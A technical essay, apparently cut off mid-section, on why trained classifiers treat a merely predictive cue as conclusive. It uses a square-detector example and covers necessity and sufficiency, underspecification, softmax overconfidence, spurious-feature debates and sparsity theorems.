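# Why trained classifiers treat a predictive cue as conclusive

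## Necessary, sufficient and merely predictive features

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into "cat" and "dog" or emails into "spam" and "not spam". Programmers now usually build one from examples rather than writing the rules by hand. They attach the right class to each example (its label) and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs match the labels. The trained model then classifies unlabelled inputs by their features, such as a colour, a contour or a word. Any feature that a classifier could use in this way is a cue, and a cue is predictive if its presence makes the label more probable in a given set of data.

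A cue can predict a class well even when the class also requires other features, or when the cue is unrelated to the class and merely appeared alongside it in the data. Trained classifiers often produce near-certain outputs from one such cue. Machine-learning researchers usually discuss the resulting errors as "spurious correlation" or "shortcut learning", terms that cover several different faults. The logical concepts of necessary and sufficient conditions help to tell these faults apart.

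### A detector of squares

Suppose that someone trains a detector of squares on 1,000 drawings of four-sided figures, made up as follows.

| | Four equal sides | Sides not all equal |
|---|---|---|
| Right angle | 500 squares | 25 other rectangles |
| No right angle | none (these would be rhombuses) | 475 other figures |

Right angles appear in 525 of the drawings, and 500 of those are squares, so a drawing with a right angle has about a 95% chance of being a square. In a second collection, of 500 squares and 1,500 other rectangles, that chance is 25%. The geometry of squares is the same in both collections, and only the number of oblong rectangles differs. A difference of this kind between a model's training data and the data it is later used on is called a distribution shift.

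Swartz (1997), in *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions*, calls A necessary for B if the absence of A guarantees the absence of B, and sufficient for B if the presence of A guarantees the presence of B. For a classifier, A is a feature or set of features of the input, and B is the input's membership in the class. A right angle is necessary but not sufficient for a square in both collections and in any other, whereas the 95% and the 25% are specific to the two collections.

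In the first collection, four equal sides predict squares perfectly, 500 times out of 500, because the collection happens to contain no rhombuses other than squares, but they are still not sufficient for being a square. Shaffer's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the standard definitions, on which p is sufficient for q, and q necessary for p, just when "if p, then q" holds. This conditional is false only where p is true and q is false, so "if it has four equal sides, it is a square" is true of the 1,000 drawings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) describes the general problem that, on this reading, any truth is a necessary condition of any other statement, so the sun's being made of gas becomes necessary for elephants to have four legs. In classification, a sufficient feature has to guarantee the class for every figure that could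 turn up, including those nobody drew.

A cue can also predict that a figure is a square without being part of what makes it one. Suppose the first draughtsman used blue ink for 480 of the squares and for 20 of the other figures. Blue ink then predicts a square at 96%, slightly better than the right angle does. The entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a reason why something is so from a reason for thinking that it is so. If Lambert livens up every seminar he attends, his presence is the reason why the seminar is good, but if he just has a knack for picking good seminars, his presence is only a reason for thinking that this one will be good. Blue ink is likewise only a reason for thinking that a figure is a square, and it stops being one if the ink is no longer used mainly for squares.

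### Putting numbers on necessity and sufficiency

Outside geometry few features are strictly necessary or strictly sufficient, and graded versions are of more use. Pearl, in *Probabilities of causation* (1999), supplied them with questions of law and medicine in mind: would this patient have stayed well without the exposure, and would that healthy person have fallen ill with it? Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, carried the two quantities over to the features of a text. Write $Y$ for the label and $y$ for the class in question. Let $F$ be 1 where the input has the feature and 0 where it has something else in its place, and let $C$ be the rest of the input (its context). $Y_{F=1}$ is the label that the input would have if someone put the feature in, and $Y_{F=0}$ the label that it would have if someone replaced the feature. The probability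 of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) are then

$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(Y_{F=0} \neq y \mid Y = y, F = 1, C\big)$$

$$\mathrm{PS} = P\big(Y_{F=1} = y \mid Y \neq y, F = 0, C\big)$$

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that an input that has the feature and belongs to the class would change label if the feature were replaced. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that an input that lacks the feature and is outside the class would enter the class if the feature were added. Averaging over contexts gives one PN and one PS for each feature.

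For the right angle the sums are short. Take the 500 squares and push each one sideways, so that the right angles go and the sides stay equal. All 500 become rhombuses, every label changes, and PN is 1. For PS, take the figures that have no right angle and are not squares, which means the 475. Give each a right angle and leave its sides unequal. None becomes a square, and PS is 0. (In the second collection PN is again 1, but PS has no value there, because every drawing already has a right angle and there is nothing to average over.)

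| Feature, in the first collection | Chance of a square when it is present | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right angle | 95% | 1 | 0 |
| Four equal sides | 100% | 1 | 0.05 |
| Blue ink | 96% | 0 | 0 |
| Right angle and four equal sides together | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The 0.05 comes from the 500 figures whose sides are not all equal. Making their sides equal turns the 25 oblongs into squares and the other 475 figures into rhombuses. So a cue that is never wrong in the training data can have a probability of sufficiency of 0.05.

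It would be convenient to read PN and PS off the counts. Pearl shows that nobody can do so in general, and that the usual shortcut formulas hold only under extra assumptions. One of these formulas puts PS at

$$\frac{P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x')}{1 - P(y \mid x')}$$

where $x$ stands for the presence of the feature and $x'$ for its absence. For the right angle this comes to (0.95 − 0)/(1 − 0), or 0.95, when the true value is 0. The formula assumes, among other things, that inputs with the feature and inputs without it would respond alike to having it. In the first collection they would not: nearly every figure with a right angle also has equal sides, and no figure without one does. Anyone who judged sufficiency from the frequencies alone would therefore take the right angle to be almost conclusive.

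PS can differ between two causes even when an effect requires both and they play the same logical role. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) gives the example of a fire that needs both a struck match and oxygen. The PS of the match is roughly the probability that oxygen is present, which is close to 1, while the PS of oxygen is roughly the tiny probability that someone strikes a match. If two independent coin tosses decided whether the match and oxygen were present, each would have a PS of 1/3. If the two always occurred together, each would have a PS of 0, because both would be missing whenever there was no fire. PS also depends on the mix of cases in the squares example. Replacing 95 of the 475 figures with rhombuses raises the PS of the right angle from 0 to 95/475, or 0.2. Replacing all 475 would raise it to 1, even though the collection would still contain 25 oblongs, which have right angles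 but are not squares. A PS of 1 in one body of data therefore does not prove strict sufficiency, although a PS below 1 rules it out.

Joshi and colleagues sort features by their probability of sufficiency (PS) and probability of necessity (PN). A feature with high PS, such as the sentence "the movie is brilliant" in a film review, is sound evidence. They call features with low PS spurious and divide these by PN. A director's name in a review has low PS and low PN. Changing the name doesn't change the verdict on the film, so the feature is irrelevant. The word "not" has low PS but high PN in the task of deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. Its presence alone doesn't determine the answer, but deleting it often makes the answer impossible to determine.

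Under this classification, the right angle is a "spurious" feature of squares, which is a poor word for something any correct detector must take into account. Joshi and colleagues recognize this. They think a model should depend on a feature with high PN, and that the fault lies in ignoring the other features the label also requires. In their experiments, removing a necessary feature from a model's internal representation hurt its accuracy badly, whereas removing an irrelevant one did not.

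They also admit that the strict standard may be too strict for language. It counts a feature as spurious unless the feature is sufficient in every context, and context can arguably modify the effect of any word or phrase, so every feature would be spurious. Whether a feature is necessary can also depend on context. If the first sentence reports that a woman was happy and the second that she angrily remarked "This will not work!", the two conflict with or without the "not". Their solution is to treat sufficiency as a matter of degree and count a feature as sound when its probability of sufficiency (PS) is high. That seems right for most classes of practical interest, although "sufficient" will then usually mean "sufficient in nearly all the contexts that matter".

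### Joint and alternative conditions

A right angle and four equal sides are joint conditions for a flat, closed, four-sided figure to be a square. Each is necessary, and they are sufficient only together. Swartz lists seven conditions for squareness in all. Alternative conditions are each sufficient alone, and none is necessary. Swartz's example is getting from Calgary to Vancouver, which a traveller can do by air, rail, car or horse.

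Overlooking a necessary condition leads to false positives, while overlooking a sufficient one leads to misses. A detector that checks for a right angle but ignores the sides calls oblongs squares. A clerk who counts arrivals in Vancouver only from airline passenger lists misses people who came by train. Each error corresponds to a familiar fallacy in Shaffer's account. The detector's error corresponds to affirming the consequent: "All squares have right angles, this has a right angle, so it is a square." The clerk's corresponds to denying the antecedent: "Whoever flew here has arrived, she did not fly, so she has not arrived."

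Pearl proves that adding an independent requirement for an outcome can lower the original cause's probability of sufficiency (PS) but leaves its probability of necessity (PN) unchanged. Adding an independent alternative route to the outcome can lower PN but leaves PS unchanged. This report is mainly concerned with overlooked joint conditions, so PS is the more relevant measure.

Most real classes mix the two patterns. A short circuit burns a house down only if something flammable is nearby, and lightning or arson could also have started the fire. The philosopher J. L. Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. Some classes may not fit even this scheme. Shaffer recounts Wittgenstein's argument that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions captures the concept of a game, since games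 resemble one another only in overlapping ways. Colin McGinn replies that a definition may exist even if it is hard to find. Whoever is right, nobody has a list of conditions for "game", "toxic comment" or "suspicious transaction" against which to check a model, and this makes it harder to catch a model that treats one feature as conclusive.

### Sufficient in the world and sufficient for the model

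Everything so far concerns inputs and their true labels. The same questions apply to a trained model if we replace the true label with the model's output. A feature is sufficient for the model if its presence makes the model output the class with high confidence, whatever else the input shows and whether or not the input belongs to the class. For example, a right angle is sufficient for a square detector that responds only to right angles, although it isn't sufficient for a shape to be a square. A classifier treats a predictive cue as conclusive when the cue is sufficient for the model but not for the class.

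*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) defines an "abductive explanation" of a prediction as a set of features whose present values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) calls a smallest such set a "sufficient reason" and notes that one decision can have several.

Checking such a guarantee is not practical for image classifiers, and *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) starts from a weaker test. It masks all but a small set of pixels and checks whether the model still gives its original answer. In one example, a ResNet50 (a widely used image network) correctly classified a picture of a ladybug with a confidence of 0.46. It also answered "ladybug" when shown only a small patch of the picture. When a few more pixels were uncovered (10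 according to the caption, 20 according to the text), the answer changed to "adolescent newt". The patch was enough against a blank background but not alongside the extra pixels, so the masking test does not establish sufficiency in the full sense, only that a set of pixels is enough when no other visible pixels favour a different answer.

In current language models, too, a feature's necessity can be a weak guide to its sufficiency. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families choose a financial adviser for each of 100 invented clients and name the three client details that had weighed most. The researchers tested necessity by changing one detail at a time and checking whether the choice changed. They tested sufficiency by keeping one detail, blanking out the other 17 and checking whether the choice stayed the same.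 Among the details that the models named, the rankings by necessity and sufficiency correlated only weakly, between 0.18 and 0.35 depending on the model. In a second task, rating the risk of prompts, the correlation ran from 0.38 to 0.87. Four of the eight "models" are GPT-5.4 at different reasoning settings, so these ranges cover fewer than eight distinct systems.

Statisticians use the word in yet another way. A "sufficient statistic" is a summary that keeps all the information in the data about the quantity being estimated. For example, the number of heads in a run of independent tosses is as useful as the full sequence for estimating a coin's bias. A cue would be sufficient in this sense if, once it was known, the rest of the input added nothing to one's estimate of the label. Four equal sides have that property in the first collection. But a cue can have the property and still leave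 the odds of the label at 60 to 40, so the property doesn't guarantee membership of the class. A cue can also lose the property when the data change.

### How a classifier is trained

The detector of squares is simple enough to train on paper. Let $a$ be 1 if a figure has a right angle and 0 if not, and let $e$ be 1 or 0 in the same way for four equal sides. The model computes a score

$$s = w_a a + w_e e + b$$

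where the weights $w_a$ and $w_e$ and the constant $b$ are the numbers that training adjusts. It turns the score into a probability of "square", $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$ (in this formula $e$ is the mathematical constant), so that a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 3 means about 95%. A neural network works out its own features through many layers of arithmetic before it reaches a step like this one, and with more than two classes it computes a score for each.

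Training usually measures error with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.69 when that probability is 50%, 0.05 when it is 95%, and 3.0 when it is 5%. Gradient descent lowers the average loss in small steps. At each step, it calculates how the average loss would change with a slight change in each weight (the gradient), then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

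If the detector starts with all its weights at zero, it first gives every figure a 50% probability of being a square. The squares push both weights up, and the 25 oblongs push $w_a$ down a little. For a step of size $\eta$, the first update raises $w_e$ by $0.25\eta$ and $w_a$ by $0.2375\eta$, while $b$ stays at zero. The two weights rise by nearly the same amount because the two features nearly always occur together in the data. Either feature alone now produces a positive score, so the detector would classify both oblongs and rhombuses as squares. Later steps correct the error on oblongs, but the data contain no rhombuses to correct the other error.

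*Counterfactual Feature Regularization for Expansion-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's margin on an example as the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. A positive margin means the model's answer is correct. As the margin grows, the loss shrinks, and so does the gradient that the example contributes.

A detector that uses only the right angle does best on the first collection by giving 95% to every figure with a right angle and close to 0% to the rest. Its margin is then about 3 on each square and about −3 on each oblong. It classifies 97.5% of the 1,000 drawings correctly, and its average loss is 0.10, compared with 0.69 for guessing 50% every time. A detector that used only the equal sides could bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero.

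These figures hold for the training distribution, the mix of inputs from which the training examples come. The test distribution is the mix on which someone later measures the model. On the second collection, the right-angle detector gets 75% of its answers wrong, and its average loss rises to 2.3, over three times that of the 50% guess. Engineers commonly hold back part of their data to test a model before release. Drawings held back from the first collection would give little warning of this failure, because oblongs would be as rare among them as in the rest, and they would give no warning about rhombuses.

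## The argument from the objective: nothing asks for a second condition

In the first collection, a detector that relied on the right angle alone would misclassify only the 25 oblongs. Without them, 975 drawings remain: 500 squares, which have both a right angle (A) and four equal sides (B), and 475 other figures, which have neither. Four rules now classify every drawing correctly. They differ only on disagreement cases (inputs where two cues that always agreed in training point to different labels), and the collection no longer contains any.

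| Rule for "square" | Both features | Neither feature | Oblong (A only) | Rhombus (B only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | square | not | square | not |
| B | square | not | not | square |
| A and B | square | not | not | not |
| A or B | square | not | square | square |

No other rule over these two features fits the drawings. A rule has to give an answer for four combinations of features. The drawings settle two of them and leave two open, each with two possible answers, so four rules fit. That number rises fast with the number of features that always agree. If every square were also in blue ink and no other figure were, 64 rules would fit, and a fourth such feature would raise the number to 16,384.

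The cross-entropy loss cannot distinguish between the four rules, because it is an average over the drawings in the collection and has no term for an oblong or a rhombus. In the detector with the score $s = w_a a + w_e e + b$, every square scores $w_a + w_e + b$ and every other figure in the collection scores $b$. With $b$ at −5, weights of 10 and 0 give rule A, and weights of 0 and 10 give rule B. The loss is 0.007 in both cases. Weights of 8 and 8 give "A and B" if $b$ is −10 and "A or B" if $b$ is −6, each with a loss of about 0.001. Larger weights would bring all four losses arbitrarily close to zero.

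Gradient descent does not close the gap for this detector. Since $a$ and $e$ are equal on every drawing, each step moves $w_a$ and $w_e$ by the same amount, and the difference between them stays what it was before training began. Suppose that $w_a$ started 2 higher than $w_e$, and that training goes on until the squares score 5 and the other figures −5. The weights are then 6 and 4, an oblong scores 1 (a 73% probability of "square"), and a rhombus scores −1. Had the starting values been the other way round, the rhombus would have passed and the oblong failed. More drawings from the same source would change nothing. (Neural networks show more regular preferences among the fitting rules, and experiments with planted features measure these.)

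### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-back data from the training distribution. The paper distinguishes this from a structural conflict, in which the best model for the training data has to use a misleading cue. One example of a conflict is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink could carry information that the rest of the image lacked, so the most accurate model on those images had to use it. The trimmed squares contain no such conflict, because "A and B" and its three rivals all get perfect scores there.

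Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Early on, infections grow exponentially at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average time a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference. Many pairs of $\beta$ and $D$ therefore fit the counts equally well, but their forecasts of the peak can differ by orders of magnitude. The starting value of $D$ in the fitting procedure determines which forecast it produces.

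To look for the same thing in large models, D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 fifty times on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices. The fifty networks averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a network's score on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones.

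In a second test, the researchers trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to rate how similar two sentences are. Their ratings all correlated about equally well with human ratings, at 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then measured whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between a version's gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. So versions with nearly the same task score relied on gender as a cue to very different degrees.

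The seed doesn't explain everything, though. Average accuracy on the pixelated photographs fell 56 points to 19.7%, and the differences between seeds were small by comparison. Pixelation destroys information, so part of that fall may have nothing to do with a badly chosen rule. But even when the objective doesn't determine the rule, something else, such as the network's architecture or the training procedure, can push every run toward a similar one.

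### Learners built to look for more

Several older methods had a different goal from the one the loss expresses. Ryszard Michalski, who worked on machine learning with logical rules in the 1970s and 1980s, distinguished two kinds of description. A characteristic description gives the properties that members of a class share, to distinguish the class from every other possible class. A discriminant description gives only enough to separate the class from a stated set of examples outside it, called the contrast class. For the trimmed squares, "has a right angle" is a complete discriminant description, while a characteristic description would add the equal sides.

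It would also add any other property the squares happened to share. If all of them were drawn in blue ink, it would add blue ink as a condition and reject a square drawn in black. Someone also has to supply the vocabulary of properties, which is manageable for drawings of polygons but very hard for photographs.

Patrick Winston's doctoral thesis at MIT (1970) described a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from line drawings of toy blocks that a teacher presented. It depended on near misses, which are examples outside the class that differ from its members in one important respect. The teacher showed the program two uprights and a lintel, labelled "arch", then the same blocks with the uprights touching, labelled "not an arch", and the program recorded that the uprights must not touch. For "square", an oblong is a near miss that teaches equal sides, and a rhombus is one that teaches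 the right angle. If a near miss differs in several respects at once, the program cannot reliably determine which one matters. The method needs a teacher who already knows the conditions and presents the examples in a helpful order, which few people who collect a million photographs from the web can provide.

Tom Mitchell's version-space method, from the late 1970s, keeps every rule that fits the examples so far. To avoid listing them all, the program stores only the most specific and the most general ones. For the trimmed squares these are "A and B" and "A or B", and the other two rules lie between them. When all the surviving rules agree on a new figure, the program's answer is sure to be correct if the true rule is among them. When they disagree, as they do on an oblong, the program can decline to answer or request a label. An oblong and a rhombus, each labelled "not a square", would leave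 only "A and B".

This approach also has serious drawbacks. In the basic method, a single wrong label can permanently eliminate the true rule. David Haussler showed in 1988 that the set of most general rules can grow exponentially even when every rule is a plain list of requirements. There is also a limit that more computing cannot remove. The four rules in the table split two against two on both the oblong and the rhombus, and the same tie arises for every unseen combination whenever the program admits all possible rules. To classify new combinations, a learner has to favour some rules in advance. If it refuses to choose a rule, it keeps the second condition as a possibility but has no answer for the inputs on which the rules disagree.

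This idea has come back in the form of generative classifiers. An ordinary ("discriminative") classifier learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of the class given the input. A generative one learns $p(x \mid y)$, how probable each input is within each class, and then applies Bayes' rule, choosing the class for which $p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$ is largest. A generative model of squares would be poor if it left out the equal sides, even if the right angle were enough to distinguish squares from everything else in the collection.

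A simple generative model of the trimmed collection treats the two features as independent within each class and allows each a small chance $\epsilon$ of departing from its usual value. An oblong then has probability $(1-\epsilon)\epsilon$ among squares and $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$ among the other figures. These are equal, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the oblong is a square is the share of squares in the collection, 51%. A detector with weights of 10 and 0 gives the same oblong 99%. The generative model doesn't contain the rule that squares need both features, but it does give an oblong a low probability in both classes. A one-class model is trained only on members of the class and rejects whatever is improbable among them, so it would reject oblongs and rhombuses, and perhaps also a square in black ink if the training set had none.

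Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tried the approach with current models. For images, they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture. Their classifier adds noise to the input, has the model estimate that noise assuming each candidate class in turn, and picks the class with the smallest error. For text, they trained a language model on passages that each began with a class label, then classified a new passage by choosing the label that made it most probable.

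On five standard tests of distribution shift, the generative classifier beat ordinary training and three methods designed to counter misleading cues. On Camelyon, which tests classifiers on tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, accuracy rose from 78.3% with ordinary training to 90.8%. In CelebA, the label is blond hair and the training set contains very few blond men. Accuracy on the lowest-scoring group rose from 50.5% to 69.4%, but an ordinary classifier reached 68.9% when the classes were sampled equally. On a test with online comments, accuracy on the lowest-scoring group rose by eight points, while overall accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%.

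Li and colleagues attribute the gains to the objective, but their image experiment also changes the architecture, since it compares a diffusion model with ResNets. They say that generative classifiers relied for decades on weak models of $p(x \mid y)$, which is much harder to learn than a boundary between classes. They trained each of theirs on one graphics processor in two to three days. Classifying an input still takes a lot of computation, especially with a thousand classes, because the model has to run at least once for each class, and many times for each when the input is an image.

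### Why the output is confident

The simplest source of false confidence is the rule itself. A detector that applies rule A gives an oblong the same 99% confidence as a square. That is a fair estimate within the trimmed collection, where every figure with a right angle was a square.

The form of the output adds to the problem. With $K$ classes, a classifier converts its scores $f_1, \ldots, f_K$ into probabilities with the softmax function,

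$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r}}$$

A softmax classifier's probabilities always add up to 1 and depend only on the differences between its scores. Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs receives a photograph of a chair and computes scores of −20 for "cat" and −26 for "dog". Both scores may be far below anything in training, but the probability of "cat" is still 99.8%. The classifier has to divide all the probability between "cat" and "dog" because it has no "neither" class.

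Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove something stronger for a large family of networks. A ReLU is a unit that passes on its input if that is positive and outputs zero otherwise. A network of such units divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and is linear (up to a constant) within each. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$. Beyond some point $\alpha x$ stays in one region for good, and each score there has the form

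$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + c_k$$

The gap between the highest score and the others therefore grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and the highest probability tends to 1. This holds for almost every direction $x$, under the mild condition that no two classes have the same vector $v_k$ in a region. By contrast, Hein and colleagues show that the output of radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near stored points, approaches equal probabilities far from the data.

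The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, and pixel values are bounded, so the experiments matter more for images. A network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, had an average top confidence of 95% on test images of those classes, 80% on pictures of house numbers and 83% on smoothed noise. Adding noise images to training, and penalizing confidence on them and on the nearby variants with the highest confidence, lowered the noise figure to 10%, the minimum possible with ten classes. Average top confidence on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of other kinds of object, was still 76%.

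*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later qualifies this result. It proves that adding a suitably built extra class rules out arbitrarily high confidence, and that in ReLU networks this class comes to dominate the original ones as inputs move away from the data. So the usual output layer has this defect, but not every possible output layer does.

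Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, dispute the general picture. Across eight datasets of images and text, they found that outputs drifted towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. For a classifier, that constant is close to the mix of labels in the training set, which for the trimmed squares would be 51% "square". They trace the drift to the later layers, where unusual inputs produce weaker signals, so the network's fixed constants determine the output. They also report exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network.

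The two findings are compatible because Hein and colleagues make inputs larger, while Kang and colleagues make them stranger, for example by rotating digits or replacing photographs with sketches. Even in the CIFAR-10 figures, confidence falls on unfamiliar pictures, though only from 95% to around 80%. But an oblong is neither enormous nor strange, and it has the right angle at full strength, so there is little reason to expect the internal signal to fade. For a disagreement case close to the training data, the choice of rule probably explains more of the confidence than distance from that data does.

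### Whether every single-word correlation is spurious

If the objective lets a model rely on one predictive word, one response is to remove such words' predictive power from the data. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) defend the principle behind this response in *Competency Problems*. They define a competency problem as one in which no single feature carries any information about the label, so that with two labels $p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$ for every feature $x_i$, and they argue that understanding language is such a problem. "Amazing" predicts a favourable film review, but a competent reader does not decide on that word alone, because it can follow a negation or be sarcastic. On this view, the correlation reflects how reviewers tend to write, and every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious.

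Their model of how the correlations arise is short. People who assemble a dataset draw examples from an unbiased source, but when feature $x_i$ appears with the "wrong" label they discard the example with probability $r_i$ and draw again. The share of examples with the feature that carry the favoured label is then

$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{2 - r_i}$$

Discarding half of the unwelcome examples raises the favoured label's share from 50% to 67%. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change that share and only makes small biases easier to detect. A word that appears with the favoured label 52% of the time is 0.4 standard errors from an even split after 100 occurrences and 4 standard errors after 10,000.

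The task in the SNLI dataset is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Gardner and colleagues found a very large number of words in the dataset with a detectable bias. They then gave a trained model single words as its only input. The model's probability for "entailment" was 14.7 points higher for the 50 words with the strongest statistical link to that label than for the 50 with the weakest. The gap for "contradiction" was 12.5 points. They admit that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

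Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies with a toy grammar. Each sentence has a subject, a linking phrase and an adjective, as in "the pizza was delicious". The linking phrase and adjective together determine the sentiment, and the subject has no effect on it. "Was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing" are positive, while "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious" are negative. A parameter $\alpha$ sets how strongly pizza is associated with praise and sushi with complaint. Two others, $\beta_+$ and $\beta_-$, set how often positive and negative sentences use "was" rather than "wasn't".

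In this grammar a word can predict the label for three reasons: diners may like pizza ($\alpha \neq 0$), complaints may contain more or fewer negations than praise ($\beta_+ \neq \beta_-$), or the use of negation may not cancel out the adjective's own leaning ($\beta_+ \neq 1 - \beta_-$). Every word is uninformative only if $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta_+ = \beta_- = 1/2$, which would mean that people praise food with "wasn't disappointing" as often as with "was delicious". People don't write like that, so some words predict the label even when no one is biased.

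A word can also affect the label without predicting it. In the perfectly balanced grammar, the adjective alone predicts nothing, yet swapping it reverses the sentiment of every sentence. Eisenstein concludes that the words worth worrying about are those like "pizza", which can predict the label well even though swapping them doesn't change it. A new group of diners is enough to break the link between "pizza" and the label, whereas the link between "delicious" and praise would break only under a much more radical change. Identifying words like "pizza" takes knowledge of the subject, because counts alone aren't enough. He concedes that neither criterion distinguishes the adjective from the negation, although only the adjective has anything to do with sentiment on its own. Joshi and colleagues build on this reply and argue that words like the negation, which do affect the label, are the more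 common case in language tasks.

The disagreement is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues grant that "amazing" is useful for sorting reviews, but object to it as a test of understanding. Their definition is too broad to be a criterion for finding faults in a classifier. Suppose that $\beta_+$ and $\beta_-$ are both 0.9 and half of the sentences are positive. Someone who knows only that a sentence contains "delicious" should then put the chance that it is positive at 90%. That estimate is wrong only if they keep it after reading "the pizza wasn't delicious", where the rest of the sentence shows that it is negative. Gardner and colleagues are right that no word is sufficient, but it doesn't follow that a word should have no weight.

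### Whether using few features is a fault

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a reason to want a classifier that relies on few features. Suppose a classifier is trained to tell cats from dogs on photographs that all happen to have a red pixel in the top left corner. A rule that labels each animal correctly fits these data, and so does a rule that labels them correctly when the pixel is red but swaps the labels when it is yellow. The second rule fails on every photograph with a yellow pixel in that corner. It also depends on one more feature than the first, so a preference for sparse rules, those that use few features, would exclude it.

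Let $f$ be the true rule and $h$ a learned rule, each of which depends on at most $k$ of $n$ features. Let $S$ be the set of all features that either rule uses. The number $d$ measures how flexible the rules are: it is the largest number of examples that they can label in every possible way (4 for arbitrary rules over two yes-or-no features). The theorem states that, for some constant $C$, after

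$$m \ge C\,\frac{d + k \log n}{\epsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon}$$

training examples, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every such $h$ that fits all of them has an error of at most $\epsilon$ on any new data in which the features in $S$ have the same joint distribution as in training. All other features may change in any way whatever. The proof rests on the fact that neither rule uses anything outside $S$, so the two disagree exactly as often on the new data as on the old.

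A second version relaxes the "same distribution" requirement. Any event that involves only the features in $S$ and has probability at least $\epsilon$ in the new data must have had at least $r$ times that probability in training. The number of examples needed then rises roughly in proportion to $1/r$.

In the trimmed collection, $f$ is "A and B", the learned rule might be "A", and $S$ contains both features. The theorem's guarantee for the learned rule covers any change in ink or paper. But if a tenth of the new figures are oblongs, which had probability zero in training, $r$ is zero and the guarantee no longer applies. Leaving B out of the learned rule doesn't help, since the true rule still uses it. A preference for sparse rules makes things worse, because "A" and "B" use one feature each and the correct rule uses two.

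With the 25 oblongs back, the theorem gives a useful bound. Oblongs make up 2.5% of that collection and 75% of the second one, so $r$ is 1/30. An error confined to oblongs can therefore become at most 30 times as common, and the right-angle detector's error increases by exactly that factor. The theorem covers only rules that make no mistakes on the training examples. Once those examples include an oblong, the remaining rules are "B" and "A and B", and both classify the second collection perfectly. They would disagree on a rhombus, but the guarantee does not extend to rhombuses.

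Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't enough for the new data to match the old only on the features the true rule uses, or only on those the learned rule uses. Checking the condition requires knowing which features the true rule uses, and someone who knew that would have little need for the classifier.

They also tested sparsity on census data, training a model on Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 and then applying it to Texans. They varied how many of the 711 data columns the model used by changing a penalty on its weights. Accuracy in Texas was 81.7% with 8 columns, peaked at 86.8% with about 100, and fell to 77.3% with about 700, while accuracy on Californians held back from training stayed near 87.6% from 100 columns upwards. The researchers compared the two states one column at a time, so they showed an association but did not test the theorem's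 condition. Some of the drop in Texas may also come from columns for categories that occur only in California, which were zero for every Texan. Still, the model with 8 columns was less accurate than the one with 100 in both states, while the model with 700 was less accurate only in Texas, so testing on Californians alone would not have revealed the drop.

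## Theory of training: learning slows once examples are classified

The cross-entropy loss cannot choose among the four rules that fit the trimmed squares, but gradient descent always arrives at some rule. Which one depends on how strongly each example acts on the weights, and that changes as training goes on. With two classes, the loss on an example with margin $m$ is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Its slope, leaving out the sign, is

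$$g(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

An example's pull on the weights is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label. At each step, a weight changes by the sum, over all examples, of the example's pull times its value for that weight's feature. The pull is 0.5 at a margin of 0, where the model is undecided, and falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. A misclassified example with a margin of −4 has a pull of 0.98.

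The 500 squares therefore have a combined pull of 250 at the start of training and 3.3 once each has a margin of 5, whichever feature produced the margin. If right angles produced it, the squares then add almost nothing to the weight on equal sides, even though every square has equal sides.

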